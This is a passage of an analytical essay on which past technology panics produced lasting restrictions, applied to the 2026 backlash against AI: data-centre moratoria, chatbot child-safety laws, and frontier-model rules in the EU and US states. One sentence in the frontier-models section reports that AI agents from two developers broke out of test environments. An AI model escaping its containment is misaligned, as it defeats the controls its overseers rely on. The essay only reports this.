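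The contrast between comics and television shows most clearly that stronger evidence did not always lead to restrictions. Congress never limited television violence despite dozens of studies, while Wertham's unreliable case histories helped bring about a comics code that lasted for decades.

Evidence had more influence on how strict a rule remained. The NIH loosened its Guidelines as researchers learned that the standard laboratory bacterium was safer than they had feared. That required an agency able and willing to revise its own rules.

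### Points of control and concentrated industries

Comics and Dungeons & Dragons make a good test of whether a point of control matters. Both panics were American, concerned children, rested on poor evidence and had a psychiatrist among their leaders. But comics had to pass through wholesalers, and their publishers accepted a strict code. Dungeons & Dragons had no comparable bottleneck, and its publisher changed only a few names.

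Radio is the main exception. Licensing gave the American government a tighter hold over radio than over any other medium of the time, but the alarm over thrillers produced only voluntary promises. The threat of losing a licence may have made a binding rule unnecessary. If so, strong government control can restrain a medium more while producing fewer formal restrictions.

This factor also looks more predictive in hindsight than it is. Nearly every trade has a bottleneck, and it is tempting to call it a point of control only after someone has enforced a rule there. When senators looked for the bottleneck in the comics trade beforehand, they ruled out the wholesalers, who later made the Code effective.

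An industry's ability to police itself probably depends less on concentration among producers than on whether distributors will turn away those who break the rules. Film suggests that concentration helps, since the Production Code weakened once the big studios had to sell their cinemas. But comics had dozens of competing publishers, and they adopted a lasting code. Role-playing game publishers did not, although TSR dominated the trade and could have bound most of it by itself.

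### Free speech and children

Constitutional protection of speech does not appear to have prevented restrictions in the United States, where 8 of 11 panics left a lasting restriction, compared with 6 of 10 elsewhere. However, only 3 of the 11 American panics left a law that officials still regularly enforced after 20 years, compared with 4 of 10 elsewhere. Neither difference means much with so few cases, but free-speech law may affect the form a restriction takes more than the chance of getting one.

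American film offers the clearest comparison because the country and the medium stay the same. State censor boards did not last long after the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to film, but the industry's own age ratings are still in use. The Comics Code is the best evidence that protected speech can still be controlled, because it restricted crime stories more thoroughly than most laws could have.

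Aiming a rule only at children seems to help it survive, at least in recent decades. All seven lasting rules that limited everyone's access to a medium or a game date from before 1956, while four of the five aimed mainly at children date from 1990 or later. The best comparison is between two internet laws of the 1990s. The 1996 ban on indecent material, which would also have restricted adults' speech, failed in court, while the 1998 law on children's privacy survived. But the privacy law also had the advantage of regulating data rather than speech, so its focus on children may not be the only reason it survived.

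Restricting only children avoids the strong objection that a law treats adults like children, but the law still has to survive in court and keep political support. California's games law applied only to sales to minors, and the courts still struck it down. South Korea's night-time gaming curfew for minors survived a constitutional challenge but was abolished after it lost political support.

### Why rules outlive the alarm

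The economist Anthony Downs gave an early explanation of why rules can survive when interest fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divides the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts are worried, but the public isn't.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from those who benefit from the present arrangement.
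4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue usually takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

The last stage differs from the first because governments may have founded institutions and programmes during the second stage. Downs thought these almost always persisted. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed when Downs wrote, after attention had moved on. It proved a weak example, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Some programmes the office started, such as Head Start, still operate.

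*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, counting when the government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation in each policy area. Activity rose to a peak and then fell, but in the areas that could be compared it averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before. Much of the activity after a peak consisted of replacing existing bodies, as happened to Downs's own example. The 66% is a rough figure, because the "before" period was only seven years long for areas that peaked in the 1940s, but it supports Downs's claim that government rarely returns to where it was before the alarm.

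The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 American state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, according to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Chance largely decides close votes, so the policies that narrowly lost show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost too. A century later, just under 80% of the winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the losers, some of which had passed at a later attempt. Freitas-Groff concluded that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, and found no sign that policies generate their own support over time.

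The political scientist Eric Patashnik reached a different conclusion from six case studies. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, argues that reforms last when they destroy the existing network of interests around a policy and change who has power over it. He studied reforms made on behalf of the general public and without the backing of powerful groups, as Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains. A review by Kamarck, a former White House official, *Reinventing Reform*, describes what became of several of them:

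- **Airline deregulation** lasted because it removed the foundations of the old system of controlled routes and fares.
- **The 1986 tax reform** closed many loopholes but left legislators with the same reasons to create new ones. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code.
- **The 1996 farm law** cut subsidies, but crop prices fell and substantial subsidies were back by 2002.
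- **A 1988 expansion of Medicare**, the health insurance programme for older Americans, charged beneficiaries higher premiums. Wealthier ones objected to paying for coverage they already had, and Congress repealed it almost immediately.

The two accounts differ on whether a lasting policy needs defenders, but both may be right about different kinds of rule. Canada's comics offence survived for 69 years with no visible supporters because hardly anyone gained from repealing it, as Freitas-Groff's explanation would predict. Rules that people keep enforcing look more like Patashnik's successes. The Comics Code drove several of its strongest opponents out of business, European crop rules left few growers with a reason to fight them, and console makers built the ratings into their terms for publishers.

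South Korea's curfew is closer to the 1988 Medicare law. It left the games industry intact and as eager as ever for repeal. It also gave adults, whom it had never targeted, a reason to complain when they lost access to *Minecraft* because of it.

### Ageing critics and newer worries

Restrictions may also end because their supporters grow old and the technology's young users become adults. Marshfield's ban on arcade games supports this explanation. The town's voters twice refused to lift the ban, then lifted it when people who had played *Pac-Man* as children were in middle age. The other lasting restrictions that have since ended were in force for between 34 and 69 years, which is about as long as one would expect if this explanation is right.

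Most of those endings have a more specific cause, such as a court ruling or a new way for film-makers and comics publishers to reach their audience. France's 1949 law is the best counterexample, because a minister was still using it in 2023, long after the children it first protected had grown up.

Alarm can also fade because people start worrying about a newer technology, as Orben's model predicts. Congress, for example, lost interest in restricting social networks as MySpace declined. But the timing often doesn't fit. Worry about radio thrillers peaked more than a decade before television spread, so television cannot explain why no binding rule followed. Comics are an even stronger counterexample, because publishers adopted their strictest code in autumn 1954, when most Americans already blamed television and radio for some teenage crime.

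A new worry probably helps rules already in force survive. Campaigners who have moved on no longer demand enforcement, but no one works to repeal the rules either.

### Technologies held back for decades

Nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials are a harder test because a lot of money or many lives depended on whether people went ahead. The research group AI Impacts chose them for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies, and Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

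**Nuclear power.** In his nuclear study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger compares four countries:

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| France | The government launched a huge building programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. Nuclear plants supply about 70% of the country's electricity |
| United States | Regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s |
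| Germany | The government decided to close all its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the last shut in April 2023 |
| Italy | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones |

Trigger events only partly explain which panics left restrictions. Germany and Italy acted against nuclear power after accidents abroad, but France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. In the United States, nuclear costs were already climbing around 1970, years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

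Heninger's estimate of what the United States gave up depends on a comparison with coal. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that, 800 terawatt-hours, came from nuclear plants instead of coal, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, the saving would be $16 billion a year. At 25 deaths from coal per terawatt-hour, the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. But the $20 saving is based on the assumption that Americans could build reactors about as cheaply as South Koreans, at a quarter of the present cost. If nuclear power instead replaced natural gas, which has taken the place of much of the coal, it would save almost no money and prevent about a tenth as many deaths.

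Heninger cites a study of Germany's closure of half its nuclear plants. It estimated that the closures cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were estimated at only about $0.2 billion.

Critics of the American nuclear rules often blame the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. Korzekwa believes that scientists don't support the models regulators use, and calls public support for the present rules "gravely mistaken". Guerra and Khlaaf dispute such criticism in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) and argue that officials are undermining nuclear regulation to supply electricity for AI. Rules that have lasted half a century can still come under pressure when a technology becomes more valuable.

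**Geoengineering.** Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's second study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country had tried it when the study was published.

Scientists themselves did much to restrain research on geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Outdoor experiments have fared worse. Projects in Sweden and California collapsed after objections from environmental groups, activists and scientists, according to AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering*, which calls the fears unfounded. Opponents argue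 that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but stopping experiments also prevents researchers from testing whether it is. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that by 2025 more people were presenting geoengineering as an emergency remedy.

This restraint rests largely on norms, so most of it would fail the 20-year test. It also shows how much influence a small field can have over a young technology, as Berg and his colleagues had over recombinant DNA in 1974.

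In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Ethics committees rarely allow them. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved at least 720,000 years of life. The think tank IFP cites a review of trials since 1980 that found no deaths among more than 15,000 participants. Sceptics quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* say that the Covid-19 challenge studies yielded little of value and that ordinary trials could already recruit 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine.

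Korzekwa thinks such restrictions last for a common reason. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but they get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they refuse. This asymmetry only matters where a technology needs permission in advance, as reactors, challenge trials and genetically modified crops in Europe do. The NIH, by contrast, funded the research it regulated and shared the credit for discoveries, which may explain why it relaxed its rules so readily.

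Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. Industries usually cut their costs as they build more, so the early rules kept nuclear power expensive by limiting the number of reactors. This gave later governments less reason to want it. Video games, by contrast, spread quickly, improved with every generation and acquired millions of users who would resist a ban.

Korzekwa says the summary sounds more confident than he is. His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, since a drug company, for example, could not have collected most of the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but he can't tell whether such events changed opinion or only gave existing opponents a memorable example. Heninger is unsure whether activists made American reactors expensive on purpose or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

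### Ranking the factors

The table ranks the eight factors by how well the cases support them overall.

| Factor | Helps to get a restriction adopted? | Helps to keep it alive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A point of control | Yes, though radio is a serious exception | Yes, while the technology still passes through it |
| 2. Weak constitutional protection | Affects the form more than the chance | Yes, for laws |
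| 3. Restriction aimed at children only | Somewhat, since the 1950s | Somewhat |
| 4. A newer technology that draws the alarm away | No, it can stall a campaign | Yes, but often as a dormant law |
| 5. A concentrated industry | Somewhat, for industry codes | Somewhat |
| 6. A trigger event | Sometimes, by speeding up a law | No clear effect |
| 7. Critics who age while users grow up | No clear effect | No, it may slowly weaken a restriction |
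| 8. Strong evidence of harm | Little, except in court | Affects strictness more than survival |

A requirement for approval before use may be one of the main reasons restrictions last. It helps explain why Europe and the United States treated genetically modified crops so differently, but France also requires approval for nuclear reactors and built dozens of them.

Eight factors, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and there are only 21 cases, so several factors can't be separated. Film, American comics and console games all had both a point of control and companies able to bind most of the trade. Dungeons & Dragons had such companies but no point of control, and the campaign against it failed, but one case can't settle which of the two factors matters more. The shift towards rules for children happened in the same decades as American courts extended free speech protection to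 new media, so either change could account for the rules that survived. The effects of critics ageing and newer worries emerging are just as hard to separate, because both happen over time.

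## What restrictions has the backlash against AI produced so far?

By December 2026 the backlash against artificial intelligence had produced hundreds of binding rules in the United States, but nearly all limit where companies can build data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Most of these rules are local and temporary. A few states regulate chatbots that children use, or require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The European Union has stronger powers over the models themselves. All these rules are far too recent for the 20-year test, so for now they can only be sorted by legal form, whom they bind and whether they expire.

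### Alarm in the polls and at the midterms

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, then levelled off at 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited. Pew's question measures mood rather than support for particular policies. Gallup asked about policy in 2025, and 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In October 2026 the polling partnership AP-NORC reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The three questions are too different to form one trend, and only Pew's was repeated.

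People can also worry about AI without basing their vote on it. In the midterm elections of 3 November, data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. Campaigns still spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. Many candidates talked about electricity bills as much as AI.

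Democrats took control of Congress and won governorships from Republicans in at least five states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Data Center Watch, a tracking project, assessed 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported bans or pauses. David Crowley, who won in Wisconsin, had opposed a pause until his Republican opponent attacked him for it.

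It is much harder to show that the issue won anyone an election. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory, but Democrats also won races across the country that year. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided the result. Politicians who believe that the issue decides elections will still act much as they would if it did.

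### Local votes and pauses

By the day after the 2026 midterms, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only five measures.

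Not all 46 results were bans. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 66% to 34% to require voters' approval before the city could create large tax-subsidy districts, which any kind of developer might use. Boulder City, Nevada, asked voters to allow data centres in a nearby valley, and the count treats the rejection of such a proposal as support for tighter controls. Opponents also tend to collect signatures where a project has already made people angry, and the 41 measures on the November ballot came from only eight states (Merino, 2026, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*). The results are good evidence of what happens when a contested project reaches the ballot, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

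Councils have acted far more often than voters. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counted more than 300 local bans or moratoria (temporary halts) adopted between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026. Counts vary by source. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported "at least 100" in late July, while Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave the highest figure in October. Even 500 would be just over 1% of the country's roughly 39,000 county, city and township governments, though developers have probably never been interested in most of the others.

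Most local moratoria are meant to give officials time to write rules, as Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, explains. Cambridge did the same with recombinant DNA in 1976. Their lengths vary enormously:

| Place | Length of the limit |
|---|---|
| Oakland, California | 45 days |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four months |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months |
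| Superior, Wisconsin | One year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 |
| Monterey Park, California | No end date |

Some councils were closely divided over how long a pause should last. The Memphis council rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 tie before passing the shorter one 7–5. Councils can also extend a pause. In November the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its pause to 30 June 2027.

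Monterey Park's restriction is the closest to a permanent ban. Its voters approved Measure NDC by 10,321 votes to 1,362 after months of argument over one proposed project. The measure prohibits data centres throughout the city, and only another popular vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Campaigners said it would protect air, drinking water and public health.

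Several places restricted data centers before any developer had asked to build one there. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for the "mega data centers" it halted in November, and neither Harpersville nor Independence County had received a specific proposal. A local government gives up very little by refusing a project nobody has proposed, so it is not yet clear whether these places would keep their rules if a company promised jobs and tax revenue.

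A developer blocked in one town can also try another. Superior adopted its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior has no authority. Brookings expects the pauses to do little to slow construction nationally. But Aton points out that a patchwork of local rules delays the industry and raises its costs, and that lobbying hundreds of councils is harder than lobbying a few legislatures.

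### State bills and two governors' orders

State legislators used to compete for data centres. Tim Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental justice group, reviewed 308 bills from the years up to summer 2025 and found that about 32% created or increased incentives for developers. In the 2026 sessions, the share was 11% of 473 state and federal bills. Bernard (2026) adds in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that some of the remaining incentives were meant to reduce the harm from data centres, for example by rewarding companies that capture waste heat.

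Far fewer bills became law. States had enacted 47 by the end of July 2026, counting formal resolutions:

- 16 imposed new regulations on data centres
- 9 reduced existing incentives
- 12 required data collection or a study
- 2 increased incentives, both in April 2025.

Withdrawing a tax break leaves a company free to build at its own expense, so only the first group can contain restrictions in the sense used for earlier panics. California passed seven data-centre laws in 2026, mainly to make projects more transparent. According to Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, local officials there evidently wanted more, and cities and counties had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans since June.

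By early December, no state was known to have enacted a law imposing a general halt on large data centres, but two governors had each ordered such a halt.

**New York.** On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes use on average. The pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, for which the order sets no deadline, according to law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) described it as a halt of up to a year, which is Hochul's estimate. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical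 care or education are exempt.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new data center projects until an audit was complete, citing the risk that their demand for electricity would make the grid unreliable (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*). About 300 large projects faced delays, but many others fell outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). A Democrat will take over as governor and decide whether to continue the pause.

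New York's legislature had wanted a stricter rule, and on 4 June it passed a one-year halt on state permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, which counted 15 states with moratorium bills. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that in December campaigners were still urging Hochul to sign a tougher law than the order.

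Before that, Maine had come closest to a statutory halt. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

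Congress had passed no law on data centres by the end of July. The most drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive laws on AI safety and protections for workers. Their bill is unusual in using limits on construction to control AI itself. Bernard found that many local activists dislike AI, but that this motive is almost absent from state bills, which deal with water, noise, power and costs regardless of what the computers are used for.

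### Children and chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. The alarm over them resembles earlier media panics much more closely, because it centres on children and particular events triggered it. The best known is the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on the service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide.

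Garcia's lawsuit got further than Sheila Watters's suit against the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements avoided a trial and left other courts without a ruling on the free-speech question.

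New York and California both regulated companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, in force since that November, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar provisions. It also requires operators who know that a user is a minor to suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. It allows people injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000.

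Neither law bans children from using AI companions. California's extra protections, like the federal children's privacy law of 1998, do little for a child who gives a false age. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban for minors. That month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, much as Australia's law does for social media accounts. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September, but that inquiry did not itself impose any restrictions.

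In November 2025, Character.AI went further than either state required and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer bid over $32 million for the platform at auction. Character.AI said in December that the service would continue and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

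The case is a warning to rivals about the cost of lawsuits, though it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the company's failure, since it had also lost its founders to Google and shut out some of its keenest users. Its ban on open-ended chat for minors was a company promise that never applied to anyone else.

### Frontier models

Fears about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

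For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after their AI agents had broken out of test environments.

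The backlash only partly explains the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed. As with American radio licensing, the legal framework was already under development when the public became alarmed.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let officials stop a company from training a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar New York law, the RAISE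 Act, in December 2025. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but does not apply until January 2027.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Unlike the film studios' Production Code, the accord gives distributors no reason to turn away a company that breaks its commitments.

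### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have also tried to remove state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts, Congress and whether states yield to the pressure.

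The order also called for legislation to replace state laws with a national standard, but with exemptions for child protection and most regulation of data-centre infrastructure, the subjects where regulation has the most public support. It included no such exemption for state laws on frontier models. Opponents of these state laws argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in competition with China, while state officials reply that Congress has offered little to replace the laws.

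Whether federal law should override state laws on AI was still being debated in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic conceded that the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

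### Who is bound, and for how long

| Measure | Type | Whom it binds | Expiry | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre pauses | Local moratorium | Developers in one area | Usually, from 45 days to more than five years | Environmental, economic |
| Monterey Park's ban | Local law | Developers in the city | None | Environmental, health |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Governor's order | Data centres of 50 megawatts or more | When the state finishes its study | Environmental, economic |
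| Texas pause | Governor's order | About 300 large projects | When the audit is complete | Reliability of the grid |
| Companion chatbot laws, New York and California | State law | Chatbot operators | None | Moral, child safety |
| GUARD Act | Federal bill | Nobody unless enacted | – | Moral, child safety |
| Character.AI's limit on minors | Company promise | One company | At the company's discretion | Moral, child safety |
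| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | EU law | Companies offering models in the EU | None | Catastrophe, rights |
| Frontier laws, California and New York | State law | The largest developers | None | Catastrophe |
| White House accord | Industry commitment | Six companies, voluntarily | No legal force to expire | Safety, including catastrophe |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Federal bill | Nobody unless enacted | Would end once Congress passed AI laws | Economic, catastrophe |

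The temporary rules are mostly about land, water and electricity, and they prohibit some of what companies do. The American laws on child safety and catastrophic risk have no end date, but they mostly require companies to warn, plan and report. Only the EU combines permanent rules on AI models with the power to take a model off the market, and by early December it had not used that power.

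## What does the record predict for AI?

Past panics suggest that the backlash against AI will leave some lasting rules but will not stop the technology. The most likely rules are duties to protect children from chatbots and to disclose information about AI. A federal licensing system for the most capable models is much less certain, and a lasting national ban is very unlikely. Some critics of such forecasts think opposition to new technology nearly always fails, while others think AI is too different from film or comics for the comparison to help.

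### The case that the backlash will fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that opponents of AI will probably lose, using the example of Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe in Venice. In the early 1470s he asked the Doge to act against the printing press, which he said was teaching young girls sin and ruining writers, but the Doge ignored him.

The essay's main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Textiles employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand. They were mostly skilled workers defending trades that required a seven-year apprenticeship, while most of the country stood to gain from cheaper cloth. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. The essay predicts that AI's winners will likewise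 outnumber its losers. Junior lawyers may find fewer jobs, for example, but most people will pay lower legal fees. It adds that very few unions or guilds have blocked a technology in the long run.

This is a good reason not to expect a ban, but it doesn't help much in predicting regulation. Film spread around the world and still spent 34 years under the Production Code. Printing isn't a clear example of a failed backlash, since the Catholic Church later banned individual books and the English Crown licensed printers.

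The essay concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and accountants, who have far more influence over politics and the media than the Luddites had. A reader replying on Transformer argued that earlier machines changed how skilled people worked, whereas AI replaces the thinking that made them skilled, so displaced workers may have no new industry to move into. The same reader thought some past critics had been right, including those who warned about social media algorithms. Another reader objected that people accept old technologies mainly because they grew up with them.

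This forecast depends most on the professions' political power. Professional bodies already influence who may practise law or medicine, so they could try to restrict AI in their own fields without a national campaign. But so far, few of the new rules protect anyone's job. The accuracy of past critics matters less, because good evidence of harm did little to win earlier restrictions. If AI does replace thinking, it will cause more alarm, but ignoring that alarm will also be more profitable.

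### Does AI fit the usual panic cycle?

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (May 2023), Grady and Castro argued that fear of AI was following the same cycle as earlier technology panics. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation and belongs to a foundation whose donors include large technology companies. In the cycle they describe, few people know about a technology at first. Alarm rises as activists, threatened industries and journalists spread frightening claims, falls as the public gets used to the technology, and then moves on to something newer. They placed AI in the rising stage and advised legislators not to adopt rules aimed at generative AI until alarm had moved on to a newer technology.

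Alarm about AI has not faded as the cycle implies it would. Pew found Americans about as concerned in 2025 as in 2023, although many more of them had used AI by then. Waiting for the cycle's last stage also makes restrictions harder to impose, because by then a technology has users and investors who will resist them. Genetically modified crops had such users and investors in the United States by 1999.

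Grady and Castro's own history shows that rules can outlast the fears that led to them. In the 1980s, for example, a British panic over violent films on video cassette led Parliament to require official classification of videos, a rule that still exists. Their history also shows that organised workers can win payment. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because it feared that recordings would replace live players, and it lifted the ban in return for royalties. Writers and artists may likewise find it easier to win payment from AI companies than a ban.

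*History's message about regulating AI*, an older Brookings essay, takes a middle position, arguing that governments should regulate a technology's effects and not the technology itself. It points out that American officials regulated railway rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. But governments can evidently regulate both, since Congress also required particular brakes and couplers on trains in 1893, and the NIH regulated recombinant DNA by technique.

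### What makes AI different

Some of the warnings about AI come from its developers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The experts the paper cites put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at only 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Among the earlier cases, only recombinant DNA had insiders who raised the alarm, and binding rules followed within two years. AI developers' warnings may persuade fewer people, because the developers have kept building AI.

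AI is also still becoming more capable, whereas comics never became more dangerous and the biologists' standard bacterium turned out to be safer than they had feared. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event occurred, experts gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Together these figures imply roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, which could revive the alarm just as it was fading.

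Large models need specialised chips and data centres, which gives governments something to control. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that officials can track. But a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial control may also not be enough, because a single AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants.

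Competition between countries makes a pause harder, and Grady and Castro argue that a pause would only help adversaries. But rivalry can also lead to restrictions. On 12 June 2026, the American government used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

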